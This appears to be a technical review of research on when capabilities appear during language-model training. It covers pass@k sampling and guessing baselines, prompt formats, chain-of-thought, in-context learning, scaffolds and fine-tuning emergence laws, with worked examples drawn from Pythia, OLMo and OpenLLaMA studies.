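The guesser succeeds because the answer key is used to pick out the correct sample. Picking one sample out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits of information, more than the 10 bits needed to specify a number between 1 and 1,000. The model learns nothing from sampling, but the scoring supplies enough information to make up for a complete lack of ability.

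A rare success is therefore evidence of a capability only if it is more frequent than guessing would make it. One way to estimate the guessing rate is to check a model's answers to one problem against the correct answers to other problems. This catches a model that produces common numbers, but it misses one that guesses using the numbers in the question. A model might pick two of the three numbers in a word problem and add, subtract, multiply or divide them at random. There are 24 ways to do this, so each try would have at least a 1 in 24 chance of solving a one-step problem, and the model's pass@100 would be about 99%. Such a model has learned that the answer comes from the numbers in the question, but it can't do word problems.

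### Pass rates across the Pythia checkpoints

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, who also led the mirage paper, Levi and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k over the course of training. They used eight checkpoints for each size of Pythia, a family of openly published models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on up to 300 billion tokens. Training compute ranged over about five orders of magnitude. They randomly picked 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a benchmark of harder competition problems. They planned to draw at least 16,384 samples per problem from every checkpoint, and up to 32,768 if fewer than ten were correct. In total they drew about 900 million samples.

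They then fitted the results with the equation

−log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α,

where C is training compute and the other three quantities are constants fitted separately for each k. The left-hand side is zero when the model solves every problem and grows as the pass rate falls. E₀ is the level at which the curve flattens out however much compute a developer spends, and α determines how quickly the curve approaches that level.

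On GSM8K with k = 1, E₀ is about 2, so the pass rate would level off near 14% even with unlimited compute. This plateau disappears as k increases, and E₀ is effectively zero by k = 100. Meanwhile α rises from 0.12 at k = 1 to 0.38 at k = 10,000, so ten times as much compute removes about a quarter of the remaining distance to E₀ at k = 1, but more than half at k = 10,000. On MATH, α reaches 0.58 at k = 10,000, but E₀ falls only to about 0.45, which would cap the pass rate at 64%.

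So the same models seem to improve slowly and then stall when they get one attempt per problem, but quickly and steadily when they get 10,000. We would expect this if training raises the chance of a correct answer long before that answer becomes likely. But the plateau in this equation is at the end of the curve, where extra compute stops helping, while the dispute about emergence concerns the flat stretch at the beginning. The equation is also smooth by design, so it cannot represent a threshold like the one Du and colleagues found.

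Schaeffer and colleagues tested the equation's predictions by fitting it to checkpoints trained with less compute and extrapolating to the one trained with the most, the 12-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens. The predictions became reliable only when the fit included checkpoints within about a factor of 100 of that model's compute, or about a factor of 30 for k = 10,000. Without those checkpoints, the fitted constants were unstable. If a single smooth law governed pass rates from the start, early checkpoints should predict later ones better than this, although noisy estimates of rare successes may also contribute to the poor predictions.

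The relationship was more stable when the researchers used the probability that a model gives to the benchmark's own written solution instead of compute. On GSM8K, the constants linking this probability to pass@k stayed about the same even when the fit used only models with up to five orders of magnitude less compute than the target, but the method's predictions were no more accurate overall than those from compute. On MATH, the main constant was stable over only about two orders of magnitude. Still, the result suggests that early gains in the probability of a good solution and later gains in solving problems may be parts of one gradual process.

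Schaeffer and colleagues do not know why the probability of one particular solution tracks the pass rate so well when many other solutions are valid. Du and colleagues' objection to Xia's measure also applies here. A model that gets better at writing in the style of a mathematics solution will give more probability to the written solution, and presumably more to a wrong solution in the same style.

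### Did the models guess?

Schaeffer and colleagues give no guessing baseline, although correct guesses could affect their results. Their experiment includes very small models and values of k up to 10,000, and many answers in GSM8K and MATH are small whole numbers.

Earlier tests of the same family suggest that luck may matter a great deal. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 samples for each of 128 MATH problems. Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters, was right on 0.27% of samples (pass@1) but solved 57% of the problems at least once (pass@10,000). It's hard to believe that so small a model had a hidden ability to solve most of these competition problems. If it had solved every problem at the average rate of 0.27%, 10,000 samples would have been enough to solve them all, but it never solved 43% of them. Guessing would produce this pattern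 if some answers are numbers like 2 or 12 and others are long expressions that are very unlikely to come up by chance, though real differences in difficulty could produce it too.

On programming, however, every Pythia model that Brown and colleagues tested, including the one with 12 billion parameters, scored zero with 10,000 samples per problem. They used CodeContests, a set of competition problems in which a program has to pass a series of test cases, so a lucky guess is much less likely to succeed. They suspect that Pythia saw too little code in training. That may well be right, but a model that relied on guessing would also do well on MATH and fail on CodeContests. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, did solve some CodeContests problems, going from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000, and luck is a much less plausible explanation for that result.

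Brown and colleagues also read 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a larger, instruction-trained model, and found valid reasoning in more than 90% of them. Even on problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, the reasoning was valid in 11 of 15 answers. Three of the other four came from one problem whose official answer was wrong.

This is good evidence that the model's infrequent successes were genuine, but it doesn't carry over to much weaker models. If guessing succeeds once in 1,000 tries, it accounts for 2% of the correct answers from a model that is right 5% of the time, but half of those from a model that is right 0.2% of the time. Correct answers are therefore least trustworthy at the earliest checkpoints, where the search for hidden capabilities matters most. Reading a sample of the successful solutions from those checkpoints would be an easy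 way to check whether they were guesses.

### Why pass rates follow power laws

Plots of pass@k against k tend to have a regular shape. Brown and colleagues found that for most of the tasks and models they tested, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts was close to exp(ak^b), where a and b are constants fitted to each curve. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, one model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250.

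On a logarithmic scale, the curves of different models in the same family also had similar slopes and differed mainly in how far they were shifted sideways. A weaker model could therefore roughly match a stronger one by making some fixed multiple of the number of attempts. This fits gradual improvement better than a capability that some models had and others completely lacked, although these models differed in size and were not checkpoints from one run.

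The regular shape is puzzling at first, because for a single problem the chance of repeated failure, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, derive the power law from differences in difficulty. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over all the problems. For large k, any problem with a sizeable p has almost certainly been solved, so only those with p close to zero contribute. Suppose the density of problems near zero has the form c·p^(α−1), where c and α are constants. (This α is unrelated to the one in the Pythia equation.) Substituting z = pk turns (1 − p)^k into (1 − z/k)^k, which approaches e^(−z) as k grows, and the average becomes

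1 − pass@k ≈ c · Γ(α) · k^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant for any given α. In the simplest case, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then c and α are both 1, and the unsolved share is about 1/k, so ten times as many attempts leaves a tenth as many problems unsolved.

When k is large, a problem is almost certain to be solved in k tries if its success rate per try, p, is well above 1/k, and almost certain not to be if p is well below 1/k. Pass@10,000 is therefore roughly the share of problems that the model solves at least once per 10,000 tries on average. Like greedy accuracy, it applies a threshold to each problem, but a much lower one. To see progress on an individual problem, a researcher has to look at its estimated success rate.

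Measuring these tails takes a lot of compute, which limits how many checkpoints anyone can scan. Meir and colleagues propose a less compute-intensive procedure in which the model tries every problem once, then retries only the unsolved ones in each later round. They prove that, for a given number of attempts, this solves more distinct problems on average than staying with each problem until it is solved. They use the results to estimate the exponent α without a full set of samples for every problem.

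### More correct samples, worse chosen answers

Pass@k depends on someone being able to recognise a correct answer, which is often the hard part without an answer key. Brown and colleagues tried to pick the best of many samples by majority vote and with a reward model, a separate model trained to score answers. On MATH, the share of problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, but the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting can't select a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand samples.

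Raising the share of correct samples does not necessarily make the final answer more accurate either. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, studied power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, such as 4, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This favours answers the model was already likely to give, without any training. They combined it with a majority vote over eight samples and tested three models on three benchmarks. In seven of the nine combinations, power sampling made the vote less accurate, by as much as 18.5 percentage points.

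For example, suppose a model has three different ways of reaching the correct answer, each with a probability of 10%, and one way of reaching a particular wrong answer, with a probability of 15%. The remaining 55% is spread over hundreds of other wrong answers. The correct answer has a total probability of 30%, twice that of the most likely wrong answer, so a vote among samples will usually choose it. Power sampling with an exponent of 4 makes the probability of the scattered answers negligible. The correct answer rises to 37%, but the particular wrong answer rises to 63% because the route to it was the most likely single route. Pass@8 improves from 94% to 98%, but the vote now usually chooses the wrong answer.

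The same caution applies when researchers use pass@k to compare a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, to find out whether the training created a capability or made an existing one more reliable. Suppose the base model solves each problem in a set on 1% of attempts, while the trained version solves half of the problems on 90% of attempts and never solves the other half. The trained model scores 45% to the base model's 1% with one attempt per problem, but with 1,000 attempts the base model solves practically every problem and the trained model only half.

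A crossover between the two curves shows that the base model gives more varied answers. The base model must also beat a guessing baseline on the same problems before the crossover can show that it already had the capability and that training narrowed it. A base model that guessed at random among 1,000 numbers would also overtake the trained one, with a pass@1,000 of 63%.

### Hidden, partial or lucky

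A pass@k that rises during training while greedy accuracy stays flat could reflect a finished capability that the prompt rarely triggers, a capability that is only partly formed, or better guesses. These should affect long and short problems differently, which suggests a way to distinguish them. If the model can do the whole task but attempts it properly in only 1% of samples, it should solve two-step and eight-step problems about equally often. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, its success rate should fall sharply with length. A guesser's rate should depend on how common the answer is, and not on the number of steps. In an idealised case, the rates would be:

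| | Two steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| Finished capability, triggered in 1% of samples | 1% | 1% |
| Partial capability, 70% per step | 49% | 6% |
| Blind guess among 1,000 numbers | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The power laws offer some indirect evidence of partial learning. If a single trigger controlled a finished capability, with the same small chance of firing on every problem, the share of unsolved problems would fall exponentially with the number of samples. At a 1% chance per sample, 37% of problems would remain unsolved after 100 samples and practically none after 1,000. Researchers usually see a slower decline, which requires success rates that vary widely between problems and extend down towards zero. This fits partial learning, in which harder problems fail more often, better than it fits a single trigger. The evidence is not conclusive, because a trigger might depend on the wording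 of each problem, and most of the evidence comes from models at the end of training.

When pass@k for large k rises before pass@1, that is also weaker evidence of a hidden capability than it may seem. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is small, pass@k is roughly k times p. Suppose p doubles with every 10 billion tokens of training. Pass@100 will then reach 5% about 66 billion tokens before pass@1 does, because a hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings, even though nothing in the model is hidden. This resembles the linear network from the synthetic experiments, where a more extreme request for blue succeeds a fixed time before the ordinary one.

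Varying k could therefore serve the same purpose as varying the strength of steering. If larger values of k kept moving the onset earlier, until the success rate fell to the level of guessing, the capability would be growing gradually rather than forming at a definite moment. This test requires a guessing baseline and closely spaced checkpoints from one training run. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted each of their curves to models of all sizes at once, so we can't tell from their fits whether a capability grows gradually or forms at a definite moment within a single run.

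## Can a better prompt or scaffold bring out a capability sooner?

Sampling many answers shows what a model does with one fixed prompt. Researchers can also change the prompt, which doesn't change the model's parameters but may add information about the task. A higher score can then come from what the model could already do, from the added information, or from both.

The simplest change is to put several solved questions before the one being asked, which turns a zero-shot prompt into a few-shot prompt. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a way to activate knowledge from pretraining without more training. Researchers can also change the form of the answer, for example by asking for the letter of an option, or get the model to write out intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. They can also keep the prompt the same and change the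 decoding, the rule for picking each next token. The largest change is to add a scaffold, or harness, which is software that decides what text the model sees at each step and may give the model tools.

### Writing out the steps

In 2022 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues assembled BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 BIG-Bench tasks on which earlier language models had not beaten the average human rater. With chain-of-thought examples in the prompt, OpenAI's Codex beat the human average on 17 of the tasks and Google's PaLM on 10. Scores on several tasks had stayed flat as models grew, but with these examples they began to rise with model size.

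Smaller models now show a similar gain. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested two instruction-trained models on 25 tasks, most from BIG-Bench Hard. Chain-of-thought prompting raised average accuracy from 46% to 69% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama's accuracy rose from 9% to 85% on the word problems of GSM8K, but fell from 63% to 53% on a film recommendation task.

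Written steps can do part of the computation, so these gains do not show that the models already had the answers when asked for them directly. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, gave models a puzzle in which four letters sit in four boxes and a list of swaps moves them around. There are 24 possible arrangements, so guessing succeeds 4.2% of the time. With four or more swaps, every capable model with up to 14 billion parameters did about as well as guessing when it had to answer at once. When the largest Qwen3 model wrote down the arrangement after each swap, it was almost always right, even after 24 swaps.

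Xin then replaced one written step with a wrong arrangement and let the model continue. The largest models gave the wrong answer that matched the altered step at least 97% of the time, so they were computing the answer from the written text. Tracking boxes in writing and tracking them silently are therefore different capabilities, and success at the first is weak evidence of the second. Xin also tested eight OLMo-2 checkpoints to see when each capability appears in training, but none did the task well enough to tell. Even the final 7B model got the written steps right only 20% of the time.

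Changing the decoding method is a cleaner test, because it adds nothing to the prompt. In 2024 Xuezhi Wang and Denny Zhou had models start their answers with each of the ten most probable first tokens, then continue greedily. Some of the continuations contained step-by-step reasoning, even though the prompt hadn't asked for it. The models also tended to be more confident in the final answer when they had reasoned first, so Wang and Zhou used that confidence to choose among the continuations, without an answer key. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of the base version of PaLM 2 Large from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% of the instruction-trained version. This is good evidence that a finished base model can have a capability that greedy decoding misses, but finding out when the capability formed requires testing checkpoints from earlier in training.

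### The same questions in two formats

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compares two prompt formats over a single training run. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options and the model has to give the right letter. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives the text of each option. They adjust for length because longer answers are less probable.

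They scored checkpoints of OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU, a set of exam questions, in both multiple-choice and cloze formats. Early in training, the multiple-choice score was no better than guessing, while the cloze score was already informative. The multiple-choice score began rising at around 400 billion tokens and later overtook the cloze score, which levelled off.

Part of the threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU may therefore be the point at which their models learned to answer with letters, because even their finer measures used the probabilities of option letters. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, tested this skill alone with questions whose answers are in the prompt, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" followed by four lettered colours. Accuracy for Olmo 0724 7B went from near guessing to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training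 steps. If a step covered as many tokens as in OLMo-2, about 4.2 million, that is 340 to 420 billion tokens, close to the result from Gu and colleagues. But the timing varies between models. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that its model's multiple-choice MMLU score started to rise only at about a trillion tokens.

All the finished models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested could write out the colour every time, including those that did badly when they had to answer with a letter. A hidden capability would explain why changing the format helped the weaker models so much. But the letter format also requires a second capability, matching an answer to its label, which those models lacked.

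On MMLU itself, the early cloze signal looks more like partial knowledge. Gu and colleagues also tested 15 finished models and recorded the better of the two scores for each. The cloze score was better for eight of them, ranging from 31% to 42%, compared with 25% for guessing. Part of this small lead may arise because the correct option is sometimes the more natural phrase, regardless of the question. Scoring the options without the question would show how large that part is.

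### One fact, six kinds of question

If a model stores each fact in one place, once it has learned a format, it should be able to use that format for every fact it has already learned. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested this on 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, 100 of them from pretraining. They asked for each of 230 facts, such as a country's capital or the instrument a musician plays, in six formats with ten wordings per format.

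A fact counted as retrieved in a format if the model's average probability for the first token of the right answer scored at least 0.6, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and certainty scores 1. With four options, this is a probability of 70%. A format's onset was the first checkpoint at which the model retrieved at least a quarter of the facts in that format, so onsets come later than the first sign of better-than-chance performance.

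The prediction was that a fact should appear in a format as soon as the model has retrieved it in some other format and the new format has had its onset. For example, if the model can answer "What is the capital of France?" after 90,000 steps, and multiple choice has its onset at 99,000, then it should pick Paris from a list by 99,000. Elhelo and colleagues could not test this on 349 of the 1,380 pairs of fact and format, so they excluded them. The prediction failed for 47.9% of the remaining 1,031 pairs, and for 50.3% in the 32B version of the model.

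| Format | Onset of the format | Facts that appeared in it by the predicted checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 70,000 steps | 31.9% |
| Filling in a blank | 70,000 steps | 47.4% |
| Open question | 85,000 steps | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | 99,000 steps | 72.3% |
| Choosing the option that is not true | 868,000 steps | 41.9% |
| Judging a statement true or false | After the main pretraining stage | 65.3% |

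Elhelo and colleagues take this as evidence against a single shared store of facts. It does rule out a store in which each fact is either present or absent, but a shared store could still produce many of the failures if it held facts at different strengths. Suppose the model needs a strength of 4 to recognise a capital in a list and 6 to produce it in a sentence. It would then get a fact with a strength of 5 right in multiple choice but not in completion, even after it had started to complete sentences about better-known facts, and the study would count this as a failure.

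The direction of the failures fits this explanation. When the model could retrieve a fact by completing a sentence, the fact appeared in the other formats on time in 62% to 94% of cases. When it could retrieve a fact in either of the two formats with listed options, this happened in only 3% to 42% of cases, except when the new format was judging statements true or false. Elhelo and colleagues also think that recognising a fact requires less knowledge than producing it.

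They also tested, in a way that partly allows for differences in strength, whether the logarithm of the probability is just the sum of a term for the fact and a term for the format. If it were, no fact would be unusually easy or hard in a particular format. They rejected this simple model at every checkpoint. The interaction between fact and format, which the model leaves out, accounted for about 4% of the variance early in pretraining, 10% at the end of its main stage and 23% in the final instruction-trained model. Some of this interaction could be an artefact, since probabilities cannot exceed 1 and facts near that ceiling look more alike than they are.

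Their stronger evidence for separate storage comes from finished models. In OLMo-2-7B, they searched for small sets of components whose removal would lower accuracy on one fact in one format. For facts about official languages, removing these sets lowered accuracy on the target by 29% to 89% and changed accuracy on other formats and other facts by at most 8%. Because the search favoured sets that left everything else alone, the result shows that such sets exist but does not show that all the knowledge is divided this way.

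The same technique suggests why chain-of-thought prompting can bring out facts as well as computation. In one set of tests on Gemma-2-9B, removing the components for a format lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned in writing. Removing components for other formats hurt written reasoning more than direct answers. The model seems to reach a fact by several routes when it reasons in writing, so a step-by-step prompt may retrieve stored facts that the original question does not.

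A model may not learn a fact all at once. At many checkpoints, it can answer one form of the question but not another, so when it counts as knowing the fact depends on which form a researcher treats as ordinary.

### When worked examples start to help

Few-shot prompts can miss early capabilities because the model must first learn to use the examples. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measured how much better models predict the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how well they use what came before. This advantage appeared abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training and then stayed constant. Using examples to work out a task comes much later. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that OLMo-2 models already copied a repeated label at the first checkpoint tested. The 7B model could choose a label according to the item's class by 630 billion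 tokens, but the 1B model never learned to.

In a small synthetic setting, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) found that a few worked examples could lower accuracy below the zero-shot level, possibly because a string of separate examples is unlike the text the model trained on. Accuracy recovered with more examples.

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces the whole sequence in OLMo-2-7B with a made-up grammar. A prompt might define the endings *-or* for big, *-il* for small, *-um* for one and *-nak* for many. The prompt then gives examples of three of the four combinations on invented words, and the model must produce the fourth, "big many wug". The correct answer is *wug-or-nak*, but a model that copies the ending from the nearest example, "big one", will answer *wug-or-um*. The endings change with every prompt, so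 the model cannot have memorised them.

Yang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one part of the prompt at a time to find out which part controlled the answer. Early in training, the copied ending mattered more than the word "many" in the question. This reversed between 336 and 630 billion tokens, but the model still did no better than chance. At about 1.5 trillion tokens, it began to rank the correct form first among the four combinations more often than chance, and at about 3.6 trillion, close to the end of pretraining, it began to write the correct form unaided. Much earlier, it could copy the invented word, recall each ending and reproduce the combinations shown in the prompt.

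This long delay could mean that the model had already learned the rule but its habit of copying hid it. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, with a penalty that almost stopped its copying components from attending to the copied ending. The model still never wrote the correct form, which suggests that it had not learned to combine the endings. The early sign of progress therefore did not come with an early capability, though this result is from one kind of model at one size. The order also varied between training runs, and in an older OLMo model, control of the answer switched back and forth several times.

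### A harness that changes the score

A scaffold can have a very large effect on a current model's performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began rolling out the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. It scored 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in view when a session is too long to hold in full.

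The comparison shows that a score from one set-up can badly understate what a model can do in another. Because both scores come from the same finished model, they can't show which set-up would have revealed the capability earlier in training.

A scaffold can also do part of the task. A small model with a calculator will multiply large numbers correctly, but that doesn't show it could already multiply them on its own. Managing the context is a milder form of help, since it supplies no rules or solutions, but keeping track of what has happened is part of playing an unfamiliar game. The 99.9% is therefore best treated as a measure of what Astra can do with that harness. One way to judge how much the harness contributes is to give it to a much weaker model. If that model's score also rises to nearly 100%, most of the performance comes from the harness.

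### Did the prompt supply the solution?

The same objection applies to rich prompts, which can teach a task as fine-tuning can, but without changing any parameters. How much they can teach depends on the task. The correct letters for five four-option examples carry at most ten bits of information, which may be enough to convey the format but not the answers to MMLU's 14,042 test questions on 57 subjects. In the made-up grammar, however, the prompt supplies all the endings, and the test is whether the model can combine them.

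Replacing the labels in a prompt's examples with random ones helps show whether the examples teach the model a task or elicit an ability it already has. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues reported that this barely lowered scores on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. On those tasks, the examples mostly helped by showing what kind of question and answer to expect, which comes close to pure elicitation. If the gain disappears with random labels, the model was using the correct ones, either to learn the task or to recognise a task it already knew. Swapping the labels consistently, so that "positive" means negative, separates these two, because a model that follows the new meaning is learning it from the prompt.

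Uninformative examples, such as solved questions from an unrelated task, test whether any demonstration of the format is enough. A length-matched prompt of unrelated text tests whether the extra tokens alone matter. In a similar check with their grammar, Yang and colleagues found that deleting unrelated lines had little effect on the models' preferences, but deleting the example most similar to the question made the copied answer less likely.

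Another useful control is to run the same prompt on a weak model. Xin gave every model the same three worked examples with all their steps. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got its steps right only 22% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the 14B model, so seeing the procedure was not enough to enable the small model to carry it out reliably.

Choosing the best of many prompts can inflate a score by luck, and controls that use random labels, filler text or weak models do not prevent this. The same problem arose with overprompting in image models. Suppose a checkpoint is only guessing on 100 questions with four options each. Its average score over 20 prompts will be about 25%, but the best of the 20 will score about 33% if the guesses differ from prompt to prompt. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions, reporting its score on another,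 and tuning the ordinary prompt just as hard.

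## How much earlier does light fine-tuning reveal a capability?

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it can both bring out and teach more than a prompt can. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned many checkpoints on the same tasks to forecast what larger models could do. Their results also show how early in pretraining some extra training can produce a capability.

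### Fine-tuning moves the onset to weaker models

Snell and colleagues tested the 3, 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA models. Its developers had trained each version on about a trillion tokens and published checkpoints along the way. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K (math word problems), CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). Given five to seven worked examples in the prompt, the 7B and 13B models did better than guessing by the end of pretraining. The 3B model did not, scoring below 3% on GSM8K at best, while always giving the most common answer scores 2.6%.

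The researchers then fine-tuned the checkpoints on each task, using from a few hundred examples to the full training set, and tested them on different questions. The GSM8K examples included written solutions. MMLU has no training set, so they trained on its test questions and scored the models on a separate validation set.

After fine-tuning on the full data, the 3B model scored well above chance on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA with only 42 billion tokens of pretraining. Prompting did not clearly reveal these capabilities even at a trillion tokens, so it needed at least 24 times as much pretraining data. On CoLA, fine-tuning revealed the capability even at the 10-billion-token checkpoint.

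Fine-tuning on a full data set is hardly light, though, and the lead was shorter with less data. With the smallest MMLU training set, which had just under 900 questions, the onset still fell within the 3B model's pretraining run. The earliest model to beat guessing with a prompt had used about 2.7 times as much compute as that entire run.

### A law for the onset

Snell and colleagues measured each checkpoint's progress by its pretraining loss. As Du and colleagues had found with ordinary prompts, checkpoints with the same loss got similar scores whatever their size, and this remained true after fine-tuning. The researchers modelled the score on a task as a flat line that turns upward at one point:

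score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, E is the loss at the onset, B is the score before the onset, and A is how much the score rises for each unit the loss falls after the onset. If B is 25%, E is 1.8 and A is 100 percentage points, a checkpoint with a loss of 1.9 scores 25% and one with a loss of 1.7 scores 35%. Loss is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. When it falls by 0.1 nats, the model's typical probability for the correct next token rises by about a tenth.

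Fine-tuned checkpoints followed the same kind of curve, but with a higher E, so the onset came in weaker models. The more examples they trained on, the further it moved. Snell and colleagues described the shift with what they call an emergence law:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and C is the onset when D is 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The constant k sets how strongly more data moves the onset, and α sets how that effect changes as the data grows. The researchers put this expression into the score equation and fitted all the constants at once to the 3B checkpoints' scores, giving more weight to small training sets. They then calculated E(5) for a prompt with five examples, treating it as if it were fine-tuning on five examples.

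For example, suppose the fit gives k = 0.01, α = 2 and C = 1.80, with natural logarithms. These constants are invented, but they give a result close to the real onset on MMLU. With 10,000 examples, log D is 9.21 and its square is 84.8, so the onset is at a loss of 1.80 + 0.85 = 2.65. With 1,000 examples it is 2.28, and with 100 it is 2.01. For a five-example prompt, log D is 1.61 and its square is 2.59, so the predicted onset is 1.83. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.0 could estimate how much more pretraining it would take to reach 1.83.

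The forecast depends heavily on measurements at the smallest training sets. Suppose the developer has measured the onset only at 1,000 and 10,000 examples. A law with α = 1, k = 0.161 and C = 1.164 fits both points as well as the earlier law, but it gives a five-example onset of 1.42. A measurement at 100 examples would help choose between them, since the earlier law predicts 2.01 there and this one predicts 1.91.

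### How good the forecasts were

Snell and colleagues compared each forecast with the onset they observed when they prompted all the checkpoints, including those of the larger models. They counted a forecast as a success if it came within 0.1 nats. All four succeeded when the fit used every 3B checkpoint available for the task:

| Task | Observed onset (nats) | Predicted onset | 90% interval for the prediction | Compute ahead |
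|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.814 | 1.855 | 1.825–1.869 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 1.984 | 2.006 | 1.813–2.003 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.827 | 1.830 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.833 | 1.769 | 1.712–1.804 | 2.3 times |

The last column comes from further fits that left out later checkpoints. It compares the compute of the earliest model past the onset with that of the most heavily trained model in the earliest successful fit. So it measures how far ahead the law can forecast, not how much earlier fine-tuning reveals the capability.

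The tolerance of 0.1 nats is generous. In Meta's LLaMA 2 series, that is the difference in loss between the 13B and 34B models, so a forecast in that range could miss the model size by a factor of 2.6 and still count as a success. The observed onsets for MMLU and CoLA also fell outside the 90% intervals.

Small changes to the data could ruin a forecast. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out the last 3B checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. The researchers fine-tuned on two random subsets at each data size. When they fitted CommonsenseQA to only one of the two, the error was 1.557 nats with one subset and 0.035 with the other. On GSM8K, the 3.9 times figure comes from a fit without the last four checkpoints, although the fit without the last three narrowly failed.

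They also made one forecast that nobody could check. It concerned APPS, a set of hard programming problems of which the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16%. Fine-tuning moved the onset earlier here too. The law predicted that a model trained on the same data would begin to solve APPS problems from a prompt at about 325 billion parameters (range roughly 250 to 500 billion).

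Later work disputes the idea that the loss determines when a capability emerges. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that training runs differing only in their random seeds can split into a group that does a task well and a group that fails it. They saw this in multiple-choice questions and in grammar, which MMLU and CoLA test. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports similar randomness over the course of training, based on ten runs at each of five small Pythia model sizes. Snell and colleagues had only one run at each size, so they could not have seen such a split.

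The training data matters as well. Snell and colleagues compared OpenLLaMA with a second version trained on a different mixture of text, and measured the loss of both on the same outside text. On MMLU the onset was at 2.23 nats for the first and 2.32 for the second. If loss alone determined the capability, the two onsets would have been the same, though some of the difference could come from the versions' different tokenizers, which affect the loss per token. The emergence law predicted the order correctly, with errors well below 0.1 nats.

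### Does the moving onset point to a hidden capability?

Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out latent capabilities or accelerates a change in the model. If fine-tuning only switched on a finished capability, the onset should stop moving once there were enough examples, as it should with stronger steering. In their experiments, it kept moving to weaker models as the data grew. The law also predicts that the lead disappears as the training set shrinks to the size of a prompt, and that extrapolation was close to the observed onsets. This looks more like a capability that is partly formed, or that the examples help to teach. The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers did not test fine-tuning on only a few dozen examples, where a hidden capability should stand out most clearly.

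They also tried to move the onset on MMLU without changing the model. Increasing the number of examples in the prompt from zero to five had no meaningful effect. Prefix tuning, which trains a few artificial vectors placed before the prompt, also had no meaningful effect on the onset, although it improved models already past it. Giving prefix tuning more capacity made training less stable, so a better version of the method might do more.

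LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small update added to the model's weight matrices. Even at rank 1, the smallest possible rank, it moved the onset about as far as full fine-tuning did. A rank-1 update to a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix has 8,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16 million in the matrix itself.

A simple change to the parameters was enough, but none of the input changes the researchers tried worked. With the image generators, an exaggerated request for blue worked without any change to the parameters. The need for a parameter change here fits a capability that no prompt can use until the model is adjusted internally, but it is still unclear how much of the ability to do the task comes from that adjustment.

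### Teaching the task by accident

A fine-tuned model has seen correct answers to questions like those in the test, so its success may show only that it learns quickly. People also disagree about whether post-training, the training done after pretraining, reveals skills or teaches them. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* presents it mainly as a way to bring out what pretraining has already put into the model. It also gives the main counterargument, that post-training teaches specific skills. For example, adding fine-tuning examples from the OpenMathInstruct 2 data set kept improving performance up to a total of 14.3 million. The case that this training teaches skills is strong with millions of examples but much less clear with a few hundred.

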